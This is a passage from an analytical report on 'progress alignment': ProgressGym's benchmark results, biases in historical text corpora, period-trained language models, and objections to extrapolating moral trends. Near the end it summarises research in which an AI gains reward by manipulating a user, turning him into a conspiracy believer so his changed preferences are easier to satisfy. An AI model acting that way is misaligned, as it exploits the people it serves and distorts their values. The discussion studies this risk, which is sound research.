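How an AI system would learn moral progress from centuries of text depends on the training procedure. The table shows the scores for the follow and predict tasks. First-order extrapolation projects one century ahead, and second-order projects two.

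| Method | Follow, RLHF (of 8) | Follow, DPO (of 8) | Predict, RLHF (of 45) | Predict, DPO (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| First-order, iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| First-order, independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
| Second-order, iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
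| Second-order, independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

With DPO, plain following predicted better than any forecasting method, with a best score of 31.68 against 30.07 for second-order extrapolation. With RLHF, extrapolation did better, with a best score of 29.49 against 23.25 for plain following. But that advantage holds only if the AI system starts afresh each century; among the iterative versions, plain following scored 23.25 and extrapolation 18.07.

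Forecasting may have done well with RLHF because it broke the model less often. Repeated training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, and a round with no meaningful answers counts as zero in the follow and predict tasks. The iterative first-order method scored only 0.58 out of 8 on the follow task, which probably means nearly every round failed. Low RLHF scores may therefore have little to do with values.

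Results on the follow task support this explanation. With RLHF, second-order extrapolation scored 6.75 and plain following scored 4.28, even though a method that aims two centuries ahead should be worse at matching the present. Qiu and colleagues also attribute this result to the method's greater stability, but they don't show why it was more stable.

On the coevolve task, the lifelong method scored 38.65 out of 45 with RLHF and 36.65 with DPO. With DPO, first-order extrapolation scored 36.54 and second-order extrapolation scored 38.96. Neither extrapolative method has an RLHF score because both broke the model when combined with RLHF. The researchers did not report how the simulated people would have scored without AI influence, so we can't tell whether even the best method sped up moral change or only slowed it less than the others did.

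The researchers suspect DPO is the better foundation because it has no reward model to introduce its own biases. DPO won 13 of the 15 direct comparisons, although two of those wins were against the RLHF runs that failed. The researchers call all their results exploratory and far from conclusive, and they treat DPO's advantage as a hypothesis for later work. The published scores have no margins of error, so a gap as small as 31.34 versus 31.33 doesn't show which method is better.

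### Are the centuries different enough?

The predict task seems to have measured almost the same thing as the follow task. With DPO, every predict score is between 4.50 and 4.57 times the corresponding follow score, so a method's score for matching the present almost determined its score for "predicting" the future. We would expect this if the historical models all had similar values, because an AI system that resembled one century would then resemble them all.

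When Qiu and colleagues compared the nine models' value vectors, centuries further apart generally differed more on worldview questions, with some exceptions. On moral foundations, similarity was high between all centuries. The researchers suggest that some basic parts of morality have been stable throughout history. But they acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends, and they later trained a second set to capture those trends better.

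Stable morality and weak historical models would look alike in these data. Researchers could distinguish them by asking each model about practices on which historians know that opinion changed, such as judicial torture or religious toleration. If the 13th-century and 21st-century models gave the same answers, the models would be failing to capture that change.

A model that never learned anything would also be a useful comparison. Qiu and colleagues say that alignment methods that ignore time can't be applied to these tasks, but a program could still score a frozen model. According to PKU-Alignment's documentation page *Examinee*, the AI system begins by default as a copy of the first historical model. Suppose, to invent a figure, that any two different centuries had a similarity of 0.9. A model frozen in the first century would then score 1 for that century and 0.9 for each of the next seven,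 or 7.3 out of 8, which is higher than the best published follow score of 7.03.

The experiments also used only the 8-billion-parameter models, because the researchers had limited computing power. The larger models might differ more between centuries or degrade less under repeated training, but they have no published scores on the three tasks.

### A history that AI can't redirect

The coevolve task comes closest to the feedback loop between people and AI, but the program fixes the sequence of historical influences in advance. After the AI influences the simulated people of the 16th century, the original 17th-century model influences them next, regardless of what the AI did. An AI system can slow or speed their movement along the historical path, but it can't prevent the influence of later centuries. In a real case of value lock-in, people would have no such independent source of new values.

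The same design penalises any society that departs from history, even for the better, because the score only measures resemblance to what actually happened. Simulated people would lose points for reaching a wise view that no later century held.

It is also unclear whether the task includes a complete loop, in which the AI system learns from its own effects on people. In the paper's pseudocode, the AI system learns from the fixed historical models, which it has never influenced. But PKU-Alignment's *Judge*, another page of the documentation, indicates that the AI system questions the simulated people it has influenced.

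Qiu and colleagues make one of the main arguments for forecasting, which is that extrapolation removes the locking effect because the AI always acts on a prediction of what people's values would have been without its influence. This is true if the answers come from people the AI hasn't influenced. If they come from people it has influenced, the AI can mistake the result of its own influence for a historical trend and then push people further along it.

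The lag model introduced earlier shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the AI measures how fast attitudes are changing and places itself K years further along than its data. This has the same effect on society's steady speed as reducing the lag by K years:

v = (g + ab) / (1 + a(L − K))

In the earlier example with an unbiased AI, a one-year lag and a = 0.2, society moves at a speed of 0.83 instead of 1. If the AI forecasts one year beyond its data, the forecast cancels the lag and the speed returns to 1. If it forecasts three years beyond, the speed rises to 1.67. If the forecast exceeded the lag by five years or more, there would be no steady speed, and change would keep accelerating.

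Forecasting, like faster retraining, could end stagnation but worsen moral drift if the AI is biased. A developer could avoid worsening the drift by learning the pattern of moral change only from people who had never used AI, but that pattern would become steadily less relevant.

### From forecasts to reasoning

Even a perfect forecast of this kind only changes the strength of answers to questions someone has already thought to ask. Qiu and colleagues call the emergence of new moral concepts a foundational challenge for their approach, since such concepts seem to have been a major cause of past progress. A questionnaire written in 1300 probably would not have included a question about informed consent to medical research, so there would have been no trend in answers to extrapolate.

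Qiu and colleagues suggest combining historical data with AI systems that reason about moral philosophy. In their conference slides, they describe the data-driven route as more objective and the reflective route as more powerful and expressive. They cite "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as a philosophical model for the reflective route. An AI following this model would estimate what people would think under better conditions instead of forecasting what they will think, and that estimate is harder to check against history.

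In the funding application *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu said he next planned to improve ProgressGym's public leaderboard, run contests, and possibly test with human participants whether conversation with an AI can promote moral progress. One idea was to have the AI ask Socratic questions so that users did the moral thinking themselves. He thought the project might fail because he chose the wrong technical path, or because AI companies ignored the usable tools it produced. The application raised no money, though Qiu had written that the work would continue with or without funding.

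ProgressGym has been slow to attract outside developers. As of May 2025, ten months after its release, it had 22 stars (a kind of bookmark) and three copies made for further development, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. No independent group appears to have published scores for a new algorithm on its three tasks.

Its authors have mostly moved on to related questions. ML Anthology's *He, Zhonghao*, a list of one collaborator's publications, includes three papers he wrote with Qiu in 2025: the lock-in study, one on how AI changes the flow of ideas, and one proposing a measure of how rationally language models reason. Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu*, a profile, describes Qiu's current focus as AI alignment that supports human truth-seeking and moral progress.

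The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups ProgressGym with work by Klassen and colleagues (2024), who address changing values without using ProgressGym's historical models. They judge an AI system by how well it satisfies different parties over a whole sequence of actions. A system could make up for neglecting one group's values at one point by giving them more weight later, which a test of single answers would miss.

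*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population of users with personal assistants as social norms change. An assistant that represents its user's past values very closely may slow the user's adaptation to new norms, much as an AI with a long lag does in the lag model. The paper suggests an assistant that adapts over time but can also reason, represent several moral views, and leave its user free to decide. A forecast of future values would help the assistant adapt, at most, and would not provide the other three abilities.

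## Whose values do historical texts record?

Historical texts mostly record the values of people who could write, got into print, and left pages that a library later kept and scanned. These people differed from the rest of the population, and how they differed changed from century to century. In a model trained on old text, a change in who was writing can therefore appear as a change in what people valued. Researchers can correct part of this error if they know what their collection contains, but they can't recover opinions that nobody wrote down.

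### Who wrote, and what survived

For most of the eight centuries that ProgressGym covers, most people in Europe could not write. Historians often estimate literacy by counting how many people signed a marriage register with a name instead of a mark. This count overstates how many people left a record of their opinions, because someone who could sign her name might never write anything else. Our knowledge of medieval villagers' morals usually comes from what a priest or court clerk chose to write down.

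Access to print can also narrow while a society becomes more equal. Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, found that the share of fiction written by women fell from the mid-nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth. Women gained the vote in many countries in the same period. A model trained on novels would have proportionally less writing by women from 1950 than from 1850, so it could wrongly show attitudes to women becoming less equal.

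Many texts then disappear. Kestemont and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, estimated how much medieval narrative literature is missing, using a method that ecologists developed to count species nobody has seen. Each work is treated as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. If many works survive in a single copy, others have probably left no copy at all. The simplest version of the method gives a minimum:

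lost works ≥ (works with exactly one copy)² ÷ (2 × works with exactly two copies)

If 60 works survive in one copy and 30 in two, for example, at least 60²/60 = 60 works have probably vanished.

The formula estimates how many works are missing but not what was in them, which is what matters for a history of values. If texts vanished at random, the survivors would be a fair sample of what people wrote, but historians know the Cathars, the sect that Innocent III's crusade attacked, largely from their persecutors' writings. Suppose 1,000 texts defended the persecution and 1,000 condemned it, and that 10% of the first group survived but only 1% of the second. A researcher today would find 100 texts in favour and 10 against, and might conclude that 91% of writers approved. This survivorship bias would also create a false trend if texts from a later, more tolerant century survived equally well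 on both sides.

### What libraries scanned and programs removed

A model can't train on a surviving book until someone scans it. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015), Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds pointed out that Google's collection holds roughly one copy of each book, so an obscure treatise counts as much as a bestseller. They also found that scientific writing made up a growing share of the collection over the twentieth century. Changes in how often moral words appear in it may therefore partly reflect the growth of scientific publishing.

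Kocur measured how scanning and cleaning affected his corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The Jagiellonian Digital Library in Kraków supplied 78.6% of the text, so the corpus reflects that library's decisions about what to buy and scan. About 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. By the borders of 1914, 62% came from Austria-Hungary and only 23% from the Russian Empire, although more Poles lived under Russian rule.

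Access rules can shape a corpus as much as a library's choices about what to collect. Poland's National Library holds the best newspapers of the period, but its server refused requests for their text when Kocur gathered his material in the summer of 2026, so the corpus contains none of it.

Programs then clean the scanned text, and they remove some kinds of text more than others. Kocur's program drops a line if fewer than 55% of its words are made of letters, because such lines are often scanning errors. This removed about 10% of the lines, but those lines held 52% of all the digits. Price lists and tables are therefore less common in the corpus than they were in print, which would matter to anyone studying what people thought was a fair price. Another filter rejects documents with too many Cyrillic letters, which removes the bilingual gazettes printed under Russian rule.

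Much of what remains is hard to read. Kocur tried to correct twenty short passages of the scanned text by hand. Eleven were nearly clean, with errors in 0.68% of characters. He could not correct the other nine, in which the scanning software had interleaved two columns or run one article into another, so one writer's argument might continue in another's words.

### What is in ProgressGym's corpus?

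ProgressGym's century-by-century models were trained on four collections of documents. The shares in the table are calculated from the document counts and average lengths that Qiu and colleagues report for each collection.

| Collection | What it holds | Documents | Share of documents | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | Legal and official text, mostly American | 1,752,484 | 95.8% | 69% |
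| Early English Books Online | Early printed books in English | 60,221 | 3.3% | 18% |
| Internet Archive | Books that the Library of Congress uploaded | 13,319 | 0.7% | 11% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books out of copyright | 3,130 | 0.2% | 3% |

The mix of sources in the corpus changes greatly over time. Early printed books supply much of the text for the 16th and 17th centuries, while legal text makes up much of the later material. More than 99.9% of the documents are in English, so at best the corpus describes moral change in the English-speaking world. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

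The earliest century in the corpus depends on a handful of famous authors. The corpus's web page, PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym-HistText*, displays its first ten texts, five by the Icelandic chieftain and historian Snorri Sturluson and five by the theologian Thomas Aquinas. Neither wrote in English, and the corpus contains much later translations, two of them into Finnish. A model trained on these texts learns the ideas of two exceptional medieval men, partly in the wording of modern translators.

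The dates are rough too. All five texts by Aquinas are dated 1254, but four are from his *Summa Theologica*, which he began about a decade later. This doesn't matter when each model covers a century, but reprints cause bigger errors. The corpus dates one of the sample documents, an abridgement of Lord Kames's *Elements of Criticism*, to 1831. Kames died in 1782, and the text quotes Shakespeare at length, so a 19th-century model trained on it learns from an 18th-century critic and an Elizabethan playwright. The later date is defensible, since readers in 1831 evidently still wanted the book, but then the corpus records what people read rather than the new ideas of the time.

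Qiu and colleagues also ran the texts through Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, and instructed it to correct scanning errors, remove modern editors' notes, and translate old or foreign language into modern English as faithfully as possible. The processed version of a devotional work from 1491 begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die", then explains how a friend should pray for the sick. "Lucky ones" makes little sense in this context and is probably a mistranslation of an old phrase meaning anyone likely to die.

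A mistake like that is easy to spot, but a subtler change in meaning would not be. If a 16th-century writer called a servant "naughty", he probably meant wicked, whereas a modern reader thinks of a misbehaving child. If a 2023 model substituted a milder or more familiar moral word, it would move the text towards present values, and a model trained on the result would seem to show that morality had hardly changed. This might be one reason ProgressGym's historical models resembled each other so closely on moral foundations. Comparing models trained on the original and rewritten versions of the same texts would show how large the effect is.

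### Did religious values peak in the 16th century?

Qiu and colleagues used the corpus to plot five values over time, including religion. They had GPT-4 rate a random sample of texts on each value from 0 to 1. They then trained a simpler program to predict those ratings from a numerical summary of each text's meaning, used it to rate the remaining texts, and averaged the results for each period. The religion curve peaks in the 16th century and drops sharply after the 17th. They attribute the peak to the Reformation and the fall to the Enlightenment, scientific discovery and political revolution.

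This agrees with what historians would expect, but a change in the mix of texts could produce the same curve. Suppose that sermons always score 0.9 for religion and legal texts always score 0.3. In one century, sermons make up 80% of the corpus, and in a later one they make up 20%:

earlier average = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

later average = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The average has almost halved, although neither the preachers nor the lawyers have become less religious. ProgressGym's corpus has roughly this pattern, because religious works made up a large part of early English printing and most of the legal text comes from later periods.

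Some changes in the mix of texts reflect real changes in values. For example, printers may have produced fewer sermons because fewer people wanted them. But the share of sermons could also fall because the researchers took their 17th-century texts from one library and their 20th-century texts from a legal database, and that drop would not be evidence about religion. The corpus combines both kinds of change, and the published curve doesn't separate them.

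Qiu and colleagues use R² to report how well their program predicted GPT-4's ratings in each century. A perfect prediction scores 1, and giving every text the century's average rating scores 0. For religion, R² was about 0.8 from the 14th century to the 18th, but −0.05 in the 19th and −0.20 in the 21st. In those two centuries, the program's predictions were less accurate than the century's average would have been. The late averages may still be right. If nearly every text in a century is a legal document with a rating close to zero, the ratings vary little, and even small errors can make R² negative. But that explanation also depends on the mix of texts.

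The ratings are also ambiguous. A pamphlet demanding the closure of every monastery is full of religious language, and so is a bishop's reply. If GPT-4 gave both a high score, the curve tracks how much people wrote about religion, which would rise during a religious conflict even if belief did not.

### Models that never saw modern text

ProgressGym's historical models began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on the modern web. Several teams have since trained models from scratch on old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these, TypewriterLM, and compares it with others. Tokens in the table are words or pieces of words.

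| Model | Training text | Amount | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | English up to 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Several versions, ending between 1913 and 1946 | 80 billion tokens | 4 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | Polish, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion tokens | 0.35 billion |

These models largely remove hindsight. When Kocur asked his largest Polish model to complete a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it gave the year as 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if the union were dynastic. Unlike a modern model, it has almost no information about later events to suppress when imitating a Pole of 1900.

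Some text from after 1913 still gets into training data meant to exclude it. Library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so a filter that checks only that date can let through volumes printed decades later. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to one such volume. In their test of historical events, no version of the model identified more than 0.6% of those after 1913, even by the more lenient of two standards. But they warn that later social values could also have leaked in and would be much harder to detect. Researchers can check when an event happened, but they could mistake a modern editor's disapproval of child labour for a Victorian reformer's.

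Modern values can also enter through fine-tuning examples, because developers usually have a current model write them. Luo and colleagues required every answer to use only words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", and a separate program rejected any answer that broke the rule. This excludes modern vocabulary, but a person or model choosing among old passages can still prefer the ones that sound reasonable today. Luo and colleagues used a current language model to rank the candidate answers for quality, so some of that model's preferences may remain in the examples.

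The historical models are also less capable. The better TypewriterLM version correctly described and dated only 6% of the events before its cutoff, and the much larger Talkie-1930 reached only 35%. A poor answer to a moral question may therefore reflect the model's limited ability rather than the attitudes of its period. TypewriterLM's corpus begins in 1700, and most of it dates from the 19th century, so the model can't represent the earlier centuries that ProgressGym covers.

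Training from scratch does not widen the range of authors either. Books collected by Harvard's libraries make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, which is weighted towards American publications. Luo and colleagues fairly describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview".

Kocur's models reproduce the prejudices in their sources. When he gave them the period heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and the largest gave fabricated population figures. He argues that removing such output would make the models less useful to historians, but advises against offering the models to the public without a filter.

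Kocur's attempt to measure prejudice also shows how hard it is to score old values automatically. About 12% of the largest model's responses to neutral prompts mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. He then had five current language models judge a similar set by the same written standard, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. ProgressGym's value curves depend on ratings from a single model, GPT-4, and another model might have produced different curves.

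### How well do models represent the past?

The most thorough test so far is *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. (The Qiu here is Ziliang Qiu, not Tianyi Qiu, who led ProgressGym.) Nobody alive can say how a Victorian would have answered, so nearly all the correct answers come from texts of the period.

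Each question comes with a description of the person who is supposed to be answering. One asks how Baman Das Basu would likely have judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to the rise of Western education in India. Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist who published a history of the subject in 1922, wrote that Indians themselves had introduced Western education long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which credits Macaulay with a decisive role. Both answers are authentic, so a model can't succeed by producing a single "view of the time".

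Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. In the first, they compared the probability each model assigned to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigned to the wrong ones. Talkie-1930 did best, which suggests it has learned something about how people of the period wrote. But its lead was modest, and it gave the authentic answer the highest probability in only 25% of the questions that called for a passage in a given voice.

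In the second, the models wrote their own answers, and a current language model compared these with authentic and inauthentic passages. On the scale for passages and dialogue, authentic answers average 90.

| Model | Passages and dialogue | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong description of the speaker | 54.3 | 85.9 |
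| Talkie-1930, trained to follow instructions | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 |

Modern models with unrestricted knowledge currently imitate the past much better than Talkie-1930, a model trained only on old text, partly because Talkie-1930 struggles to follow complicated instructions. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their own answers, since the modern reasoning models could usually recognise their own weak answers when they were shown them beside authentic ones.

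The two GPT-5.4 rows are the most relevant to values. Telling the model that someone else was speaking lowered its score by almost 14 points, so who is speaking clearly matters even within a single century. ProgressGym asks its 19th-century model a moral question without saying whether a mill owner or a mill worker should answer. Any single answer therefore merges the views of people who disagreed, in whatever proportions the training text contains them.

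Underwood and colleagues found that even the best models exaggerate the features of old writing that differ most from present norms. The models make characters in 19th-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and make women excessively pious. This could lead a study of moral change to overestimate moral progress, because the past looks more different from the present than it was. Mistral's rewriting creates the opposite risk, since modernised texts make the past look too much like the present and could hide progress that did occur.

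Chronologic doesn't measure moral attitudes separately, and the researchers did not test TypewriterLM, Ranke-4B or Wieszcz-XIX. They concede that published writing over-represents elite experience, so a model could score perfectly on Chronologic and still not represent a random person in 1850.

### Can better sampling recover the missing voices?

Reweighting is the simplest remedy, and Qiu and colleagues suggest it themselves. The researcher chooses a fixed mix of text types and weights each century's texts to match it. In the earlier example, if sermons and legal texts each count for half, both centuries average 0.60 and the false decline disappears.

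The method also preserves real changes. Suppose the later sermons had become less religious and scored 0.7 instead of 0.9. The raw average would fall from 0.78 to 0.38, while the reweighted one would fall from 0.60 to 0.50. The remaining decline, a quarter of the raw one, would come from the sermons themselves. ProgressGym's researchers could try this on their religion curve by plotting each collection or type of text separately before combining them.

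Reweighting needs some text of each type in every century, and it becomes unreliable when there is very little. TypewriterLM's corpus includes trial proceedings from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and labourers testified. These proceedings make up 0.07% of the text, and raising them to 10% would require repeating every page about 150 times. The model would probably memorize those trials, and the repetition would add no information about the views of Londoners who never went to court.

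A pollster who has interviewed too few young people can use a census to decide how much weight to give them. A historian of the Middle Ages may know roughly how many peasants there were but has no sample of their opinions to weight. If women wrote 2% of the surviving texts from some century, giving women half the total weight would make each woman's text count 49 times as much as each man's. The views of a few nuns and noblewomen would then be used to represent those of all women of their time.

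Adding new kinds of sources is therefore better than repeating the old ones. *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026) announced a Boston Public Library collection with more than 16 billion tokens of newspaper text from 1795 to 1930. TypewriterLM's corpus has no newspaper collection, so this would add a great deal of everyday material. GPT-1900, another model trained on old text, already learned from both books and American newspapers, according to its training data page, *Pre-1900 Corpus*. Newspapers cover people who never wrote books, but editors and advertisers still decided what to print about them.

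Court records come closer to ordinary speech, though the Old Bailey proceedings reached print through shorthand writers and editors. Witnesses also knew a judge was listening. A defendant who might hang had a strong reason to claim the morals the court wanted to hear, which is a form of preference falsification. Such records may be more reliable on matters that nobody in court thought controversial. If a witness mentions in passing that a master beat his apprentice, and no one reacts, that is good evidence that people considered it normal.

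Private letters didn't need a publisher's approval, but their survival depends heavily on who received them. ProgressGym's corpus contains a letter that Daniel Baldwin of New Jersey sent to Thomas Jefferson in 1804, which survives because archives kept Jefferson's papers. Baldwin begins by saying it is not for him to point out the president's duty. He might have written more bluntly to a neighbour, but that letter would probably have been thrown away.

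Slavery is the hardest case and also the standard example of moral progress. Much of the American South made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, so those with the strongest objections were the least able to record them. A model trained on the surviving texts could easily give the impression that hardly anyone objected before the abolitionists began to publish. That would be wrong even as a description of opinion at the time, because it would leave out the views of most enslaved people.

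Underwood and colleagues looked for missing perspectives when they built Chronologic, and included the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, books by women, and books published in Bombay and Tokyo. Such testimony is valuable because it contradicts what slaveholders wrote about the people they owned. But formerly enslaved people who published autobiographies had usually escaped or been freed, and many wrote for white readers whose support they needed. Historians reading one book closely can allow for this by asking what the author could not say without losing that support. Model training has no comparable step, so a model learns the author's tact towards his readers as part of his opinion.

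## Can past moral change be extrapolated into a target for AI?

Past moral change can't supply a target for AI by itself, even if historians had a complete and accurate record of it. A trend only describes where values have been heading, so someone still has to judge whether that direction is good. Trends also become misleading once AI systems influence the values that the trends are used to forecast. The main alternatives are to work out what people would want if they were better informed, or to have AI reason about ethics directly, and both have serious problems.

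Searches found no published critics who discuss progress alignment by name. Several of the objections below come from the ProgressGym paper, in which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their approach, or from work on related proposals. In his funding application, Qiu argues that a method doesn't have to be perfect, because even an imperfect one could do much better than lock-in. That is a fair standard, but it assumes that following the trend in moral change is better than keeping current values fixed.

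### Does later mean better?

Qiu and colleagues call their approach "strictly value-neutral" because it makes no prior assumption about the direction of progress. But two of ProgressGym's three tasks give the most weight to resemblance to later centuries. The same program would reward an AI system for approaching 13th-century values if the nine centuries were in reverse order, and for becoming crueller if a society had become crueller every century.

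Qiu and colleagues define one answer to each question as "progressively-inclined", so the questionnaire also seems to take sides. This probably matters less than it appears to, because an AI system scores points for resembling the historical models and gains nothing by choosing that answer for its own sake. The label may also be loose. The researchers' instructions for writing new questions make the first answer the one that takes a particular value seriously, and in the printed question about loyalty, the first answer is that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. If the label refers to the first answer, few people would call that answer progressive.

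A better defence of favouring later centuries is that later generations have more experience and can learn from their predecessors' mistakes and arguments. Most people also believe that abolishing slavery and judicial torture was an improvement. Someone who extrapolates the trend needs to claim only that improvements have outweighed declines.

But anyone who makes this defence is judging past changes by their own values, so the method is no longer neutral. Without that judgement, "progress" just means change. A developer could openly list the past changes she considers improvements and train a system to find what they have in common. Other people could then dispute her list, which is an advantage over leaving her assumptions hidden. But the target would depend on her values, including any blind spots, and progress alignment was meant to move beyond those.

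### One history, with reversals

Slavery had largely disappeared from England by the end of the 12th century. But in the 17th century, English colonists built plantation economies on the enslavement of Africans and passed laws that made slavery hereditary and racial. Someone extrapolating from this change in 1700 would have expected slavery to become more widely accepted.

ProgressGym's two-century forecast would be wrong in the same way. Suppose the models for the 15th and 16th centuries produced answers condemning slavery and the 17th-century model did not. An AI system would then be trained on five votes for slavery as the expected view of the 19th century, even though slavery was illegal throughout the Americas by the end of that century.

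A longer record might smooth out such reversals, but it would still offer few data points, since nine centuries contain only eight changes from one century to the next. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, the chance of six or more improvements would be about 14%. Even a mostly encouraging record would therefore be weak evidence that the next change will be good.

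A stronger reply is to compare countries, which provides more cases. Historians can ask whether moral attitudes changed in similar ways in places with different religions, economies and governments. But countries influence one another, so they aren't independent tests. Britain, for example, pressed other countries to give up the slave trade and used its navy against slave ships.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that history is "one single trajectory", a problem they raise for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a score. They suggest supplementing history with realistic synthetic data. A simulation could produce thousands of histories, but reversals would occur only as often as the designers' theory of moral change allowed. They also warn that a system trained on a single flawed measure of progress may learn to raise the measure without improving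 anything. They suggest using several measures, which would help only if the measures had different flaws.

### Ideas that no trend contains

Qiu and colleagues concede that a trend in people's answers can't supply a moral concept that nobody has thought of yet. The term "sexual harassment", for example, came into use only in the 1970s. Pollsters in 1950 could have asked whether women should have careers, but the trend in the answers would not have shown that the harassment many women experienced at work was a distinct wrong that employers ought to prevent.

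The philosopher Peter Singer describes moral progress as an expanding circle, in which people come to care about the interests of more and more beings. An AI system that learned this general pattern might be able to apply it to beings that no earlier survey mentioned.

But the same history fits more than one general pattern. In many countries, people have also become less willing to restrict one another's private choices. On research that uses human embryos, the first pattern might favour protecting the embryo, while the second might favour leaving the decision to the people involved. Past data can't settle which pattern to continue. That takes moral reasoning, rather than forecasting, about which of them, if either, explains why the earlier changes were improvements.

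### When the trend includes AI's own effect

The lag model, an illustration with invented numbers and not a published result, shows how strongly an AI system could end up following its own influence. As before, g is the speed at which society would move without AI, and a is the fraction of the gap between themselves and the AI that people close each year. For an AI with no bias and no lag that aims K years ahead along the trend it observes, the earlier formula reduces to:

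v = g / (1 − aK)

The table uses g = 1 and a = 0.2.

| How far ahead the AI aims (K) | Speed of change | Share of the speed caused by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 year | 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 years | 1.67 | 40% |
| 3 years | 2.50 | 60% |
| 4 years | 5.00 | 80% |
| 5 years or more | No steady speed | – |

If the AI aims two years ahead, society changes two-thirds faster. If it aims five years ahead and bases its forecast on last year's speed, society moves by 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third, and so on. If it aims further ahead than that, each yearly increase is larger than the last. This acceleration can happen without anyone intending it, and the AI's forecasts could look reasonable each year because attitudes are moving in the direction it predicts.

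Runaway change can begin without a good reason. Suppose society would stand still without AI (g = 0), but a rumour moves attitudes by one unit in a single year. If K is 2, the movement fades after a total shift of 1.67 units. If K is 5, attitudes keep moving by one unit every year, and a system designed to continue moral progress would be continuing a change that a rumour started.

The threshold is 1/a years, so it falls as AI's influence on people grows. If people closed only 1% of the gap each year, the threshold would be 100 years. A system that aimed two centuries ahead, as ProgressGym's second-order method does, would still exceed it if the system learned from people it had influenced. People might ignore a chatbot whose views seemed bizarre, which would slow the process, but a chatbot that stayed a little ahead of its users would not seem bizarre to them.

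The AI would avoid the runaway case if it forecast what people's values would have been without AI. In the same model, suppose the AI knew this unaffected path and aimed K years ahead on it. Society's values would change faster for a while, then settle K years ahead of where they would otherwise have been and continue changing at their original speed. This supports Qiu and colleagues' argument for using people's uninfluenced values.

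Nobody can observe the unaffected path once most people use AI. A developer could try to subtract the AI's influence, but she would need to know how strong it is. If a were 0.2 and she believed it was 0.1, then at K = 2 she would estimate society's own speed as 1.33 instead of 1, mistaking part of the AI's effect for moral change that people had made on their own.

### Which preferences count if AI can change them?

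Even if we knew how people's values would change without AI influence, that wouldn't settle which values an AI should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem for an AI system and one person in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a reward function scores each outcome by how much the person values it. This function can change over time, and the AI's actions can influence it.

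In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. If the AI aims to satisfy the preferences Bob has at each moment, converting him produces a net gain from the third step onwards. The original Bob would have wanted the AI never to show him such material, but the converted Bob wants it to continue.

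Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI in this position and find problems with all of them. The table lists the five goals most relevant to moral change.

| Whose preferences the AI serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI can gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the start | Early preferences can become locked in |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on that path |
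| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All those the person might come to have, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often the AI can do nothing |

The third goal comes closest to following the trend of uninfluenced values. It allows for change, so it doesn't tie the AI to its user's first opinions. But Carroll and colleagues show that it can still lead the AI to alter a person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate the life. An AI serving the wishes he would have had without the AI's influence would encourage him to become a poet, and so turn him into someone who regrets that choice. Similarly, a society could admire a way of life that it would reject after trying it.

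The fifth goal is much safer because the AI may influence people only in ways that all their possible selves would accept. For Bob, the only action that qualifies is doing nothing. But the same rule can block moral progress. If developers applied it to a whole society's values, a possible pro-slavery outlook could be enough to prevent an AI from supporting abolition.

Regular retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If an AI has locked a user into a view, she may sincerely ask to stay as she is when the developer asks again what she prefers. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same influence can look desirable if the story in an example changes but the mathematics doesn't. For instance, the conspiracy theories could be replaced by useful lessons that a reluctant student later appreciates. Developers therefore can't identify good influence by measuring how preferences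 change unless they also judge the content of that influence.

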